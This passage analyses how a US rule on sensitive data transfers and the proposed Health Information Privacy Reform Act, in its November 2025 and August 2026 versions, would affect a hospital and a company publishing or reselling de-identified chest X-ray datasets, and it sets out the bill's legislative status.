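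Open publication mostly falls outside the rule, because its definition of sensitive data excludes anything already available to everyone through unrestricted, open-access repositories. NIH doesn't breach the rule when a researcher in Beijing downloads ChestX-ray14. The first posting of a dataset is less certain, since the data aren't public until then. A hospital that posts X-rays free for anyone to download probably complies, because it isn't selling them or licensing access commercially. That reasoning wouldn't hold if a Chinese company had paid the hospital to publish them.

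By the same reasoning, a collection with registered access is in a worse position than an open one. The hospital approves each user and signs an agreement, so it knows when it is giving a named person in Moscow access to the files. The arrangement still looks non-commercial if access is free and for research, but it is very probably a forbidden sale if the hospital charges a fee. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so the hospital should screen applicants by country and employer before approving them.

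### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced S. 3097 in November 2025, mainly to apply rules similar to HIPAA's to makers of fitness trackers and health apps and other companies that HIPAA does not cover. The bill's treatment of de-identified data has changed since then.

Section 8 of the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) would require HHS to write national de-identification standards at least as strict as HIPAA's. Data given to another party would qualify as de-identified only if the recipient "contractually agrees in writing" not to re-identify them and to require the same of anyone who receives them next. This condition would conflict with HHS's current position that no agreement is necessary.

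Most of the original bill doesn't apply to hospitals, because its definition of a "regulated entity" excludes HIPAA's covered entities and business associates. But the contract condition in section 8 names both. The bill doesn't amend section 164.502(d), which exempts de-identified data from the Privacy Rule, so a hospital might have data de-identified under HIPAA but not under the new standards. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act* points out that HHS's regulations could change HIPAA's own standards.

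On 30 July 2026 the Senate's health committee voted 22 to 0 for a substitute text of HIPRA. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a law firm's advisory, reports that the substitute would require at least HIPAA's expert determination, so safe harbour alone would no longer be enough. It would also ban re-identification outright, with civil penalties.

It is uncertain whether the substitute kept the contract condition. Alston & Bird's list of changes doesn't mention it. Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non-HIPAA health data* (2026) describes it as part of the bill but cites section 8, and according to Alston & Bird the substitute has only six substantive sections, so Paubox was evidently describing the original. The text of the reported bill, dated 4 August 2026, should show whether the condition remains.

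The substitute appears not to affect the hospital's own de-identification. DHInsights' *What's next for the Senate bill* (2026) reports that it would not affect business associates either. Petrie-Flom's article concludes that it would change nothing "on the hospital side", but this is slightly too broad. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026) quotes a provision that would require HHS to regulate how much data anyone may use to train or run a model, and it covers both PHI and data outside HIPAA. A hospital that trains on identifiable scans would have to follow those regulations, but they should not affect properly de-identified scans.

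For a dataset that anyone can download, the two versions would work very differently. The table assumes that the substitute dropped the contract condition.

| Who posts the files openly | Original, November 2025 | Substitute, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, using safe harbour | They would not be de-identified under the new standards. The effect on their HIPAA status is unclear. | HIPAA would still allow it. |
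| A smartwatch maker | They would not be de-identified, so the new privacy rules could apply. | It would need an expert determination. |
| The company, reposting the hospital's X-rays | They would not be de-identified under the new standards. | It might need an expert determination. |

Under the original, the hospital could keep a dataset public only by making each visitor accept terms first. Federal law generally treats an electronic signature like one on paper, so a click would probably count as written agreement. Collections like MIMIC-CXR already work this way. ChestX-ray14 and the open part of the Cancer Imaging Archive do not, so their hosts would have to put a form in front of every download, and they could do nothing about copies already in circulation.

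Under the substitute, a public dataset wouldn't need a form, because the ban on re-identification would bind downloaders directly, without a contract. The ban would do little to stop a downloader who is abroad or who keeps the results private. The entry for the reposting company is tentative because the X-rays would have qualified as de-identified under HIPAA when they left the hospital. Once they reach a company outside HIPAA, HHS might let that status carry over, or it might apply the new standard and require an expert.

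The bill has not become law. The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026) records that Cassidy reported it on 4 August, and IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a benefits association's bill tracker, lists no later action. DHInsights reported at the end of August that the bill had no date for a Senate vote and no counterpart in the House. It will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027. Cassidy's term ends that month too, so another senator would have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passed, DHInsights expects no real obligations before 2028.

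Both versions of the bill would leave stricter state laws in force, so California's clauses would remain mandatory. A hospital that includes those clauses in its contract with the company already meets nearly all of the original bill's requirements. The substitute would matter more for the X-rays, which the hospital planned to release under safe harbour. If the company expects to resell the X-rays after 2028, paying for an expert determination now would be prudent, while the hospital still has the original records for the expert to test against.
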